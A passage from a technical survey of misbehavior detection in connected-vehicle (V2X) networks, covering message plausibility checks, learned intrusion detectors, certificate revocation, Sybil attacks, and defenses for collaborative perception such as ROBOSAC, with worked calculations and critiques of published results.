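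False messages can also affect cars that never act on them. In another run, a stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating, and a second car began to move in response. The second car then accurately reported its new speed, which led a third car to speed up. Checking the second car's report would have found nothing wrong, so only the second car could have prevented this, by rejecting the attacker's report.

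### Checking whether a message is plausible

ETSI sorts checks by what they compare the message with.

| Compared with | Example of a suspicious message |
|---|---|
| Physical limits | The speed is too high for that type of vehicle |
| The sender's earlier messages of the same type | The position has changed too little for the reported speed |
| A map and other local knowledge | The position is inside a building |
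| The receiver's own sensors | Radar finds no car at the reported position |
| Other senders, or other types of message | Two cars report being in the same place |

Many of these checks need only simple arithmetic. To compare two messages from one sender, the receiver can calculate

e = ‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁ − v·Δt‖,

where xₜ and xₜ₋₁ are the two reported positions, v is the reported velocity, and Δt is the time between the messages. It raises an alarm if e is larger than sensor errors could explain. The cars in the simulation normally sent one CAM per second. A car that stays in one place while reporting 46.19 meters per second has an e of about 46 meters, so this check would have caught the false speed report that caused the collision. Gaber and colleagues had not yet added misbehavior detection to their simulator.

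For emergency braking, ETSI suggests several more specific checks. A warning is suspicious if

- the sender is a passenger car or motorcycle that was traveling below 20 kilometers per hour;
- its last CAM, sent within half a second before the event, shows it speeding up;
- the event is more than 100 meters from the position in its last CAM;
- the receiver's sensors contradict the lane it reports;
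- the surrounding cars do not behave as if someone had braked.

The car that sends a false warning while cruising at 100 kilometers per hour passes the first three checks, as long as its CAM does not show it speeding up. An attacker can also falsify its CAMs to show a car slowing down at a realistic rate, so that all its messages agree. The receiver then needs outside evidence, such as radar or the movements of other cars, to contradict the warning. If the attacker is hidden behind a truck, the receiver may have neither, but an honest warning would also be most useful in those conditions. This is another case of the lone-report problem, and here both ignoring a true warning and believing a false one can cause a crash.

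ETSI also describes schemes in which several cars must cryptographically confirm an event before any car accepts it. These schemes need several rounds of communication, and ETSI considers them incompatible with the current DENM protocol. The delay would also be a serious drawback for a braking warning.

### Learning to recognize false messages

Fixed rules need thresholds, and each rule checks only a few fields. A trained classifier can check a whole sequence of messages for unusual combinations. Much of the work on these classifiers uses the VeReMi datasets, which contain simulated messages with the false ones labeled. *VeReMi* (van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl, 2018) introduced the first version, which has five attacks on reported positions. *VeReMi Extension* (2020) added more attacks and realistic sensor errors.

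*FAST-IDS* (Devika S, Hari and colleagues, 2025) trained a two-stage detector on the extended data. The first stage compresses each sequence of positions, speeds, accelerations and headings, then tries to rebuild it, and flags sequences with an unusual rebuilding error. The second stage sorts the flagged sequences into 19 known types of attack.

The first stage caught 92.8 percent of the anomalous data (its recall). The second stage identified the type of attack correctly 97.8 percent of the time. If that accuracy holds for everything the first stage passes on, the two stages together catch and correctly identify about 91 percent of attacks. Devika S and colleagues also compressed the networks to run on small computers, which reduced performance by about 5 percent. Checking one vehicle takes 0.195 seconds, during which a car at 100 kilometers per hour travels more than five meters.

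Other results on VeReMi data are much worse. *Communication-Aware Quantum-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Resilient V2X Intrusion Detection and Mitigation* (Anwer, Faroog and colleagues, 2026) reports a recall of 0.626 for its own detector and 0.074 for the comparison method. Differences in how each team prepared the data and defined an attack probably explain much of the gap between 0.626 and 0.928, so the gap is weak evidence about which detector is better.

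A detector with such low recall can still have respectable accuracy. If 30 percent of messages are false, a detector that catches 7.4 percent of the false ones and never raises a false alarm classifies 72 percent of all messages correctly.

### Results by type of attack

Sedar and Kalalas (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, report results for individual attacks when some data is missing. Their detector is trained by reinforcement learning and loses more reward for a missed attack than for a false alarm. With 20 percent of the values missing at random, its accuracy was 0.82 and its F1 score 0.88 against cars that always reported the same position. Against cars that reported random positions, its accuracy was 0.92 and its F1 score 0.86. It did better than XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, on every attack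 and every pattern of natural gaps in the data tested.

The F1 score can be misleading when attacks are common. If A is the accuracy and F is the F1 score, the share of all samples that are correctly flagged attacks is

F(1 − A) / (2(1 − F)).

For the constant-position attack, this is about 0.66, so at least about two thirds of the test samples must have been attacks. A detector that raised an alarm every time would then have an F1 score of about 0.8. For random positions, the same formula gives 0.25, so the result of 0.86 is more impressive.

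Real roads should have far fewer attackers than these datasets. *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024) puts the share of misbehaving vehicles in VeReMi at 30 percent. Suppose a detector catches 92.8 percent of false messages and, for illustration, wrongly flags 1 percent of true ones.

| Share of messages that are false | Share of alarms that are correct |
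|---|---|
| 30% | 98% |
| 1% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 8.5% |

Every row uses the same detector. A car surrounded by 20 honest neighbors that each send one message per second would get 12 false alarms a minute. False alarms matter because a car that discards a true braking warning may crash.

### Attacks and traffic missing from the training data

Devika S and colleagues measured an accuracy of 85.05 percent on attacks their detector had not seen before. This result is encouraging, and it makes sense because the first stage looks for departures from normal traffic instead of known attacks. But the detector would probably miss an attacker who records a real emergency stop and sends similar values later, because those values differ very little from normal traffic. The accuracy on unseen attacks isn't directly comparable with the 97.8 percent for known ones, which measures how well the second stage identifies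 the type of attack.

Attackers can also exploit gaps in the data. Sedar and Kalalas simulated an attacker who knows the averages and typical spread of normal messages and fills missing values with numbers that blend in. Their detector had handled ordinary gaps well but was highly vulnerable to this attack, so a detector's tolerance of missing data is a poor guide to how well it resists attackers who exploit that data. In another test, the attacker created the gaps by suppressing some values, and the detector's performance declined more gradually than that of XGBoost.

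A classifier trained and tested on the same roads can learn what is normal at a particular junction, which won't help it in another city. Hermann, Remmers and colleagues (2026), in *VeReMi NextGen*, therefore use separate parts of the German city of Ingolstadt for training and testing. Their dataset covers city streets and highways, light and heavy traffic, and normal, cautious and aggressive drivers. Including aggressive drivers should make false alarms a more realistic problem, since their true messages can look odd. A fifth of the vehicles are attackers, which use 15 types of attack, including feigned braking and reports from nonexistent cars that imitate a traffic jam. According to VeReMi's *Datasets*, these attacks are harder to detect than those in the 2020 version, so high scores on the older data probably overstate how well detectors work.

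Hermann and colleagues label a message in the new dataset as an attack only if at least one value differs significantly from the truth, so missing small falsehoods does not lower a detector's score. They also insert the attacks after the simulation has finished. This saves a lot of computation, but no car in the data reacts to a false message, so the dataset cannot be used to measure how much harm an undetected attack would do.

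### Reporting a sender and revoking its certificates

A car that detects a false message can ignore it, but the sender can go on misleading everyone else. The car can therefore send a misbehavior report to a central authority. Under ETSI's specification, this works as follows:

1. The car stores the suspicious messages, with their signatures and certificates, and notes which checks they failed.
2. It adds any other evidence the check relied on, such as its own radar readings.
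3. It signs the report with one of its own short-lived certificates and encrypts it so that only the authority can read it.
4. It uploads the report when it has a connection, which may be hours later in a garage or at a charging station.
5. The authority investigates and decides what to do about the sender.

The reporting car does not wait for an answer, so it has to deal with the current message by itself. Its report helps protect other cars later. The ETSI specification does not cover how the car reacts locally.

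Some reports are much easier to verify than others. If a car signs a message with an impossible speed, that message is sufficient evidence, because only the holder of the private key could have signed it. A report that radar found no car at the stated position depends on the reporter's honesty. If two cars sign messages that put them in the same place, the authority knows that at least one message is wrong but not which one. An attacker could exploit this by claiming an honest car's position as its own and then accusing that car.

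The authority can respond in two main ways. It can put the sender's certificates on a revocation list sent to vehicles, which then reject the sender's messages. Or it can put the sender on a denylist sent only to the organizations that issue certificates, so that the sender gets no new ones. A denylist reveals less and doesn't have to be sent to millions of cars, but the sender can keep using its existing certificates until they expire. A revocation list works sooner, but only in cars that have received the latest copy.

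Revoking a vehicle's certificates is also a harsh response to a broken sensor. *Misbehaviour Detection for V2X* (2024), from the connected-car industry association 5GAA, proposes matching the remedy to the severity of the problem, for example by updating the vehicle's software instead of acting against its certificates.

The formats for misbehavior reports are more developed than the rules for using them. In the United States, SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024) specifies a general format. In Europe, ETSI published *Conformance test specifications for ITS Misbehaviour Reporting service* (2024), which manufacturers can use to test their equipment, and updated its report format in January 2026. But the European certificate policy, which sets the rules for issuing and using certificates, leaves the requirements for a reporting system to a future release.

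### One attacker with many certificates

Defenses such as the median and the ablated message ensemble assume a limit C on the number of corrupted messages. Sun and colleagues justified the limit partly by the resources an attacker needs to take over each additional sender. That argument fails in a Sybil attack, where one compromised car uses several valid certificates at once to pretend to be several cars.

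Suppose a car has eight neighbors, and one of them is an attacker with ten usable certificates. The car receives messages from 17 apparent senders, and the ten from the attacker are false. Because these are a majority, the attacker can set the median, and a robustness guarantee that assumes C = 1 no longer holds.

Changing certificates also undermines reputation systems. In T-VNets, a system described by ETSI, each car gives every unfamiliar sender a trust score of 0.5. A valid message raises the score slightly, and an invalid one lowers it by much more. But an attacker with a low score can switch to a new certificate and start again at 0.5. Honest cars also lose their good record whenever they change certificates for privacy.

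T-VNets judges a reported event by combining two numbers:

trust in the event = ρq + (1 − ρ)g.

Here g is the receiver's overall trust in the sender, q is the average self-reported quality of the information in the reports of this event, and ρ lies between 0.7 and 1. If ρ = 0.8 and q = 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, the event scores 0.72 even when g is zero. An attacker can raise q further by reporting the same event under several false identities.

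Privacy protections make the attack harder to notice, because one car's certificates must look unrelated. ETSI also requires that the authority cannot use the reports it receives to link a car's short-lived certificates to its long-term identity. Ten reports about one attacker may therefore look like single complaints about ten cars. Investigators can ask other parts of the credential system to link the certificates, and this preserves privacy as long as no single organization can link them alone. Issuers can also limit how many certificates a car has valid at once. This reduces the number of cars an attacker can imitate, but it also makes honest cars easier to track because they have fewer certificates to switch between.

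A receiver can also check messages against physical evidence, which does not depend on certificates. With radar, it can detect that only eight cars are nearby, although buildings and trucks may hide others. It can also measure each radio signal's strength and direction. If ten "cars" report positions spread across the road but their signals all arrive from one direction, they are probably one transmitter. ETSI suggests such measurements for checking positions. The first VeReMi dataset records signal strength, but neither of its successors does, so researchers cannot use them to test this defense against the newer attacks.

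## Sampling teammates until their perception agrees: ROBOSAC

In collaborative perception, vehicles and roadside units share what their sensors pick up, so each can detect objects that are far away or hidden, such as a pedestrian behind a building. *Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) proposed ROBOSAC, a defense that compares what the protected vehicle, called the ego vehicle, detects alone with what it detects together with a random group of teammates. The ego vehicle uses the group's data only if the two results largely agree. ROBOSAC works well against attacks that disrupt detection across the whole scene, but poorly against attacks on one or two objects.

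### What vehicles share

*A Systematic Literature Review on Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Wan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts collaborative perception systems by the type of data vehicles exchange. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes how a compromised vehicle can falsify each type.

| Shared data | Trade-off | How an attacker falsifies it |
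|---|---|---|
| Raw laser scans (early fusion) | The most information, but a lot of bandwidth | Calculates where laser pulses would hit a car that isn't there, and edits the scan to match |
| Feature maps (intermediate fusion) | Less bandwidth than raw scans, and usually more accurate than sharing detected objects | Uses its own copy of the network to calculate harmful changes |
| Detected objects (late fusion) | The least bandwidth, but the receiver inherits the sender's detection errors | Adds or deletes a box |

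ROBOSAC protects vehicles that share feature maps. *GCP* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each map has 16 by 16 cells with 512 numbers in each, or 131,072 in total. A false value among them is much harder to notice than a bounding box in the middle of a building.

The size of the map also helps the attacker, because many tiny changes can add up. Suppose a detection score were a weighted sum of all 131,072 numbers, with each weight either 0.001 or −0.001. An attacker who changed each number by 0.1 in the right direction would move the score by about 13. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.04. This helps explain why random changes had no effect in the tests by Tu and colleagues, while calculated ones did severe damage.

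The attacker needs the network to calculate the right directions, and a compromised car already has it. According to *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a manufacturer or service provider typically trains one model and gives it to every vehicle, because otherwise the vehicles could not interpret each other's maps. Signatures don't stop a compromised car from carrying out this attack either.

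### One frame at a time

ROBOSAC adapts random sample consensus (RANSAC), a method from 1981 for fitting a model to data that contains gross errors. RANSAC fits the model to small random samples and keeps the fit that the most data points support. In ROBOSAC, the random samples are groups of teammates. For each frame, the ego vehicle does the following:

1. It detects objects from its own feature map alone, which gives a list of boxes.
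2. It draws s teammates at random, combines their maps with its own, and detects objects again.
3. It pairs up the boxes in the two lists and measures how well they overlap. For two boxes, the measure is the intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover.
4. If the lists agree well enough, it accepts the result from step 2 and stops.
5. Otherwise, it draws another group. If B draws have failed, it uses its own detections from step 1.

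B is the sampling budget. If the comparison catches every false map, the vehicle never does worse than it would alone, because at worst it ignores its teammates for that frame.

ROBOSAC stops at the first group that passes, whereas the ablated message ensemble votes over all subsets. The ensemble's guarantee requires most messages to be honest, but ROBOSAC can work even when four of five teammates are attackers, because it uses the ego vehicle's own sensors as the reference. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *All Vehicles Can Lie* that an attacker can also corrupt this reference, for example by firing a laser at the ego vehicle's scanner.

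### How many draws the vehicle needs

Let η be the share of teammates that are attackers. If every member of a group is honest with probability 1 − η, independently of the others, then a group of s teammates is clean with probability (1 − η)ˢ. The probability that B groups in a row all contain an attacker is

[1 − (1 − η)ˢ]ᴮ.

To find at least one clean group with probability p, the vehicle must make this no larger than 1 − p. Taking logarithms and rounding up gives

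B = ⌈ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (1 − η)ˢ) ⌉.

With η = 0.2, s = 3 and p = 0.99, a group is clean with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. The formula gives ln 0.01 / ln 0.488 ≈ 6.4, so the vehicle needs a budget of 7 groups.

A vehicle with limited computing time can fix B and solve for the group size instead:

s = ⌊ ln(1 − (1 − p)^(1/B)) / ln(1 − η) ⌋.

With a budget of 5 and the same η and p, ROBOSAC can use two teammates. Larger groups improve perception, but it is harder to find one without an attacker, so a designer has to trade accuracy against computing time.

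### An exact count

The formula is only an approximation for a small team. It treats the members of a group as independent, as if the vehicle could draw the same teammate twice. In fact, each honest teammate it draws leaves a higher share of attackers among the rest. With N vehicles in total and C attackers among the ego vehicle's N−1 teammates, the exact probability of a clean group is

q = binom(N−1−C, s) / binom(N−1, s).

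With one attacker among five teammates, four of the ten possible groups of three are clean, so q is 0.4 instead of 0.512.

Li and colleagues tested their formula by letting the vehicle draw teammates until it found agreement, and recorded how often this took at most B draws. The next table compares their measurements with the exact count, which is not in their paper. The formula predicts a success rate of at least 0.99 in every row.

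| Attackers among five | s | B | Success rate, exact count | Success rate, measured | Average draws, exact count | Average draws, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 2.5 | 2.31 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 5.0 | 4.89 |
| 2 | 2 | 11 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 3.3 | 3.06 |
| 2 | 3 | 19 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 10.0 | 10.36 |
| 3 | 2 | 27 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 10.0 | 8.29 |
| 4 | 1 | 21 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 4.73 |

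The exact count explains the two low success rates, 0.89 and 0.86, which would be surprising if the formula were right. The average number of draws is even clearer evidence against the formula. With two attackers and groups of three, the formula implies an average of 4.6 draws, less than half the measured 10.36.

To reach a true success rate of 0.99, the vehicle would need a budget of 21 in the second row and 44 in the fourth. A simpler fix is never to test the same group twice. With one attacker, only six of the ten groups of three contain it, so the vehicle would find a clean group within seven draws. With two attackers, it would find the one clean group within ten draws, whereas one of Li and colleagues' frames took 39. Using the exact probability matters little for large teams. With 20 attackers among 100 teammates, a group of three is clean with probability 0.508, almost the same as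 0.512.

### Accuracy and speed

Li and colleagues tested ROBOSAC on one 100-frame scene with six vehicles from the simulated dataset V2X-Sim. The detector averaged the feature maps. One of the ego vehicle's five teammates was an attacker, which could change each number in its map by up to 0.5 and used 15 gradient steps to search for the most harmful changes. The ego vehicle looked for groups of three. The table gives average precision, counting a detection as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5.

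| Setting | Average precision | Frames with a group found in time |
|---|---|---|
| Five honest teammates | 81.3 | – |
| Three honest teammates | 78.0 | – |
| ROBOSAC, budget of 7 | 77.3 | 100% |
| ROBOSAC, budget of 5 | 76.6 | 96% |
| ROBOSAC, budget of 3 | 74.8 | 77% |
| ROBOSAC, budget of 1 | 69.8 | 45% |
| Ego vehicle alone | 63.5 | – |
| Attack without a defense | 39.7 | – |

With a budget of 7, ROBOSAC keeps more than three quarters of the benefit of five honest teammates. Of the 4.0 points it loses, 3.3 come from using three teammates instead of five. A vehicle that always drew groups of three would lose those 3.3 points even without an attack.

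The results also suggest that the comparison rarely accepted a group containing the attacker. With a budget of 1, the vehicle found a group it accepted on 45 percent of frames and used only its own perception on the rest. If every accepted group had been clean, its average precision should have been roughly 0.45 × 78.0 + 0.55 × 63.5 = 70.0, and it was 69.8. The exact threshold for agreement hardly mattered because the attack was so disruptive. Li and colleagues tried five thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, and average precision stayed between 76.1 and 78.0.

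On an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card, the ego vehicle's own detection takes 17 milliseconds and each draw takes 27. The scanners in the dataset produce five frames per second, which leaves 200 milliseconds per frame, and Li and colleagues conclude that seven draws fit. Seven draws plus the vehicle's own detection take 206 milliseconds, so the worst case runs slightly over the limit, but the vehicle usually needs only two or three draws. At ten frames per second, only three draws would fit.

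If the same vehicles stay together, the ego vehicle can find a clean group once and keep using it. This raised the speed from 14.2 to 36.8 frames per second. But the ego vehicle then stops checking, so an attacker could send honest maps until the ego vehicle trusts it, then send false ones.

Li and colleagues also tried comparing each result with the previous frame's output, so that the vehicle no longer had to run its own detection separately. This raised the speed from 14.2 to 19.2 frames per second but lowered the success rate from 0.98 to 0.85. Another risk is that a false result, once accepted, becomes the reference for the next frame.

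Yu, Wu and colleagues tested ROBOSAC in a smaller team of five vehicles, two of which were attackers. Its average precision ranged from 63.6 to 66.2 across five ways of combining the maps, compared with 56.4 for the ego vehicle alone and 77.9 to 80.7 for five honest vehicles. Some of the gap between ROBOSAC and the fully honest team is unavoidable because the ego vehicle had only two honest teammates.

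### Facing an unfamiliar attack

Unlike adversarial training, ROBOSAC needs no examples of attacks. Li and colleagues tested both defenses against projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack used in the adversarial training, and against the Carlini and Wagner attack, which the training did not include.

| Average precision | PGD | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on PGD | 75.6 | 43.2 |
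| ROBOSAC | 77.9 | 74.5 |

An ego vehicle that ignored its teammates scored 64.1 in this test, much better than the adversarially trained network did under the unfamiliar attack.

This probably overstates the effect of unfamiliarity, because the second attack is also stronger. It took 30 gradient steps instead of 15, and in *GCP*'s tests it cut the average precision of undefended vehicles to 17.7, compared with 36.7 for PGD. Li and colleagues do not report how a network trained on the Carlini and Wagner attack performs against that same attack, which would separate the two explanations. The comparison still favors ROBOSAC, which lost only 3.4 points when the attack changed.

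### Estimating the number of attackers

The formulas require η, which a car arriving at a junction does not know. Li and colleagues therefore have the ego vehicle begin by trusting all five teammates. If adding them leads to disagreement, it tries groups of four, then three, two and one. The formula for B allows one attempt with all five teammates, then up to 9, 19, 27 and 21 attempts with the smaller groups.

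When a group passes, the vehicle stops trying smaller groups but keeps trying larger ones until it runs out of attempts at those sizes, because an earlier failure may only mean that the sample happened to include an attacker. If a group of four fails and a group of three passes, there could be either one attacker or two.

Li and colleagues ran this procedure ten times for each number of attackers, with up to five draws per frame. On average, the vehicle reached its final estimate within about three frames. The estimate was correct in every run with three or four attackers and in nine of ten runs with one or two. The errors are about as common as the exact count predicts, since nine random groups of four miss the only clean group 13 percent of the time.

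Overestimating the number of attackers does little harm, because the vehicle then leaves out one honest teammate it could have used. But confirming an estimate can take many draws. With four attackers, it took 59 on average, or about 12 frames. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a fixed share of attackers, which may not hold in traffic, where cars come and go.

### What the success probability leaves out

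The probability p = 0.99 refers only to drawing a clean group. The vehicle also has to recognize that group and reject the others. Let f be the probability that a group with an attacker passes the comparison, and g the probability that a clean group passes. If the vehicle accepts a group, the probability that it contains an attacker is

(1 − q)f / [(1 − q)f + qg].

Suppose that clean groups always pass the comparison and that groups containing an attacker pass one time in ten. With one attacker among five teammates and groups of three, 13 percent of accepted groups contain the attacker. With two attackers, this rises to 47 percent, because the vehicle tests more bad groups before it finds the clean one and so has more chances to accept one by mistake. A larger budget makes the vehicle more likely to accept some group, but it doesn't lower this percentage.

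If the comparison can't detect the attack at all, the vehicle accepts the first group it samples, which includes a lone attacker in 60 percent of frames. Random sampling still protects the vehicle in the other 40 percent, but it also leaves out honest teammates.

Li and colleagues assume that an attack visibly changes the output, even when it changes the feature map only slightly. They note that future attackers might find dangerous attacks that change both only subtly, but say they knew of none at the time. Several later studies have tested ROBOSAC against such attacks.

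### When honest teammates disagree more than attackers

ROBOSAC also has trouble with lone reports, because a teammate that reveals hidden objects makes the two lists of boxes differ more. Suppose the ego vehicle detects ten objects by itself and measures agreement as the number of objects on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

| Effect of the teammates' data | Objects on both lists | Objects on either list | Agreement |
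|---|---|---|---|
| Honest teammates reveal ten hidden objects | 10 | 20 | 0.50 |
| An attacker adds one false car | 10 | 11 | 0.91 |
| An attacker erases one real car | 9 | 10 | 0.90 |

No threshold can accept the first case and reject the other two, because any threshold strict enough to stop both attacks also rejects the teammates whose messages are most useful.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, found this problem in simulated teams of three to five vehicles, where one attacker altered the feature map to add or remove one to three objects. ROBOSAC barely distinguished the attacker from honest teammates, rejecting the attacker in 1.6 to 5.7 percent of cases and honest teammates in 1.6 to 4.0 percent.

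Tao and colleagues (2026) show the contrast between crude and subtle attacks more directly. ROBOSAC stopped every attack that tried to cause as many errors as possible, but only 12 to 23 percent of those that targeted a single object or areas the ego vehicle could not see well. Average precision is a poor measure of this danger. Without a defense, the crude attack lowered it by 62.7 points and the single-object attacks by only 2 to 4, although one missing car can be enough to cause a crash.

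An attacker can also move a real object instead of adding or removing one. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) presents an attack that changes the positions and orientations of objects in real time while evading anomaly detection. Box matching can miss fairly large shifts. If a car is 4 meters long and 2 meters wide, a box shifted sideways by a meter still has an IoU of 4/12, or 0.33, with the original. Liu and colleagues' version of ROBOSAC counts two boxes as a match at an IoU of 0.3, so it would treat the shifted car as unmoved.

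When a group that includes attackers passes the agreement check, ROBOSAC doesn't fall back on the ego vehicle's own perception and can perform worse than the ego vehicle would alone. In *GCP*, Tao and colleagues tested an attack that placed errors mainly where the ego vehicle was less certain of what it saw. With two attackers, ROBOSAC's average precision was 68.1 under this attack, compared with 73.3 under PGD and 64.1 for the ego vehicle alone. With three attackers who struck more often, ROBOSAC's precision fell to between 59 and 61, below that of the ego vehicle alone.

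Objects that only teammates can see are a problem even when ROBOSAC rejects the attacker. In *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to alter feature maps so that real objects disappear, and tested ROBOSAC on three systems that let vehicles with different sensors share features. The table shows the percentage of objects that the attack removed.

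| System | All objects, no defense | All objects, ROBOSAC | Objects only teammates see, no defense | Objects only teammates see, ROBOSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEAL | 75.6 | 26.2 | 89.1 | 85.5 |
| STAMP | 91.2 | 15.4 | 88.0 | 97.8 |
| CodeFilling | 18.6 | 18.5 | 96.5 | 97.4 |

On HEAL and STAMP, ROBOSAC restored most of the objects overall but almost none of those visible only to teammates. Collaborative perception is supposed to reveal such objects, for example a pedestrian behind a parked truck. The ego vehicle misses these objects if it accepts the attacker's map, but also if it rejects every group and falls back on its own sensors, which never detected them. This fallback may explain why ROBOSAC made the result for these objects worse on STAMP.

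## Later defenses for shared vehicle perception and the attacks that test them

ROBOSAC compares two complete lists of detected objects, so a single false car hardly affects its decision. Later defenses examine each teammate separately, compare more detailed data, or keep a record of each teammate's reports. They handle crude attacks better than ROBOSAC, and some need fewer checks. But most of them still miss an attacker that shifts one car's detected position by half a meter, and an attacker can trick the more sensitive defenses into rejecting an honest vehicle.

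### Testing one teammate at a time

Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *MADE*, run two statistical tests on each teammate. The ego vehicle detects objects from its own feature map, then again after adding the teammate's map. It calculates two numbers from the results:

- The *match loss* compares the detected boxes. Each box from the first result is paired with one from the second and adds max(p − p′, 0) + (1 − IoU), where p and p′ are the detector's confidence without and with the teammate's map. If confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.4 and the two boxes have an IoU of 0.6, the pair adds 0.9. The match loss is the average over all pairs.
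- The *reconstruction loss* compares the feature maps. An autoencoder has learned to rebuild the changes that honest teammates cause, so a large error is suspicious.

The match loss hardly counts boxes that appear only after the teammate's map is added. An honest teammate that reveals ten hidden cars therefore raises no alarm, although it might with ROBOSAC. The match loss also misses an attacker that adds a false car, so detecting that attack depends on the reconstruction loss.

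To decide whether a loss is too large, the ego vehicle compares it with losses from clean data collected in advance:

p-value = (1 + number of clean examples with at least as large a loss) / (1 + number of clean examples).

With 2,800 clean examples, a loss that only 27 of them match or exceed has a p-value of 28/2,801, or about 0.01. The ego vehicle rejects a teammate if either p-value is at most 0.025 or both are at most 0.05. This should limit false alarms to about 5 percent, as long as the clean examples resemble the current traffic. MADE also assumes that the ego vehicle is honest.

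In simulated scenes with four vehicles, including one attacker, MADE caught 96 percent of attackers at medium attack strength and 59 percent at the lowest strength. It wrongly rejected 5.5 to 7.6 percent of honest teammates. At medium strength, MADE's average precision was 58.5, compared with 52.4 for ROBOSAC and 59.8 for a vehicle given the attacker's identity.

Zhao and colleagues also tested MADE on DAIR-V2X, a dataset recorded on real roads, in which one car works with one roadside unit. When the unit was the attacker, MADE scored 59.2, almost the same as the car alone (59.4). Without an attack, MADE scored only 60.6, while a car that always used the unit's messages scored 65.0. MADE therefore lost almost four fifths of the benefit of cooperation. The match loss alone scored 64.9 without an attack and 58.5 with one, so the reconstruction test seems to cause most of this reduction.

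Coordinated attackers can also evade a defense that tests teammates separately, because each can do too little damage to be detected. When all three teammates coordinated their attack, MADE scored 44.0, below the 49.6 that the ego vehicle scored alone.

### Comparing outputs and learned features

*CP-Guard* (2024) protects networks that label each patch of a top-down map. It measures how much a teammate's result differs from the ego vehicle's. Its sampling method, PASAC, does not require the share of attackers to be known. PASAC checks a group of teammates, accepts the group if its result agrees with the ego vehicle's, and otherwise splits the group and checks the parts.

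With five teammates, PASAC starts with a group of two and a group of three. It needs two checks if everyone is honest, 4.8 on average if there is one attacker, and eight if there are four. The last two counts match the averages Yu and colleagues report, 4.79 and 8.00. Checking each teammate separately always takes five checks, so splitting saves little or nothing in a team this small unless attacks are rare.

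*CP-uniGuard* (2025) extends the method with a threshold that adapts during operation. *CP-Guard+* (2025) examines the feature maps directly, so the ego vehicle does not have to produce and compare final detections for each teammate. All these methods depend on honest teammates resembling the ego vehicle more than attackers do.

LUCIA, by Wang, Muller and colleagues (2025), compares all the vehicles' feature maps and gives less weight to a vehicle whose map is far from the rest. This can fail when there are several attackers. Suppose there are four vehicles and each map is a single number, 0 from honest vehicles and 1 from attackers. A lone attacker has an average distance of 1 from the others, and each honest vehicle has an average distance of 0.33. With two attackers, every vehicle has an average distance of 0.67. With three, the honest vehicle has an average distance of 1 and each attacker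 has one of 0.33, so the honest vehicle gets less weight than the attackers.

*GLST* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds two more signals to this distance. One measures how much a teammate's features differ from a reference map in places where the ego vehicle is uncertain but its features are strong. The other measures how closely the teammate's pattern of features in those places matches the ego vehicle's. A weighted sum of the three scores determines how much influence the teammate's map has.

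He and colleagues tested GLST on OPV2V, a simulated dataset with two to seven vehicles per frame. Their main attack, Pretend Benign, keeps most of an attacker's features similar to honest ones. The table gives average precision, which was 91 without an attack.

| Defense | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers | 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 22 | 17 | 9 |
| ROBOSAC | 49 | 75 | 66 | 50 |
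| LUCIA | 85 | 25 | 13 | 11 |
| GLST | 82 | 79 | 67 | 67 |

GLST clearly handles multiple attackers better than LUCIA, and it needs no extra rounds of detection. But He and colleagues give no score for the ego vehicle alone. With four attackers, few honest teammates can remain, so a score of 67 might be no better than what the ego vehicle would get by ignoring all its teammates. The paper also reports no detection or false-alarm rates, and the attackers did not coordinate or adapt to GLST.

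GLST may also reduce performance when there is no attack, but the published tables do not cover that case. It divides each vehicle's distance by the largest distance in the team, so the vehicle that differs most scores almost zero on that signal even when no messages are corrupted. That vehicle may have the most useful view. GLST needs a reliable ego vehicle because two of its three signals depend on the ego vehicle's features.

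### Free space and earlier frames

Zhang, Jin and colleagues proposed a geometric check called CAD. Each vehicle maps which parts of its surroundings are occupied and which are free, and shares the map. If a detected car overlaps space that another vehicle measured as free, that is strong evidence that the car is fake, because laser pulses passed through the space it would occupy. But CAD needs an honest vehicle with a view of the disputed space. Zhao and colleagues also object that vehicles must send extra data that only the defense uses.

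GCP, by Tao, Hu and colleagues, checks both spatial agreement and motion over time. The motion check can expose some false objects placed where no other vehicle can see. For example, a car that moves 10 meters in a tenth of a second would be traveling at an implausible 360 kilometers per hour. The motion check depends on a trustworthy history, and a false car that moves smoothly is hard for it to detect.

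In *All Vehicles Can Lie*, Yu and colleagues also use earlier frames, but they drop the assumption that the ego vehicle's own data is correct. Their method is called pseudo-random Bayesian inference (PRBI). Measured as in the ROBOSAC example, agreement between consecutive frames was about 0.8 in normal driving and rarely above 0.3 under attack. If agreement drops, PRBI does the following for each frame:

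1. It splits all the vehicles, including the ego vehicle, into two groups and detects objects from each group's data.
2. It compares both results with the last reliable frame. If a group agrees, each member gets a point.
3. It estimates the number of attackers. A random group contains none of k attackers with a probability of about 2⁻ᵏ, so if vehicles have earned a share η of all possible points, k is about log₂(1/η). A share of 0.25 suggests two attackers.
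4. It uses Bayes' theorem to estimate how likely each vehicle is to be honest. In the next frame, it puts the estimated number of most suspicious vehicles in one group and the rest in the other.

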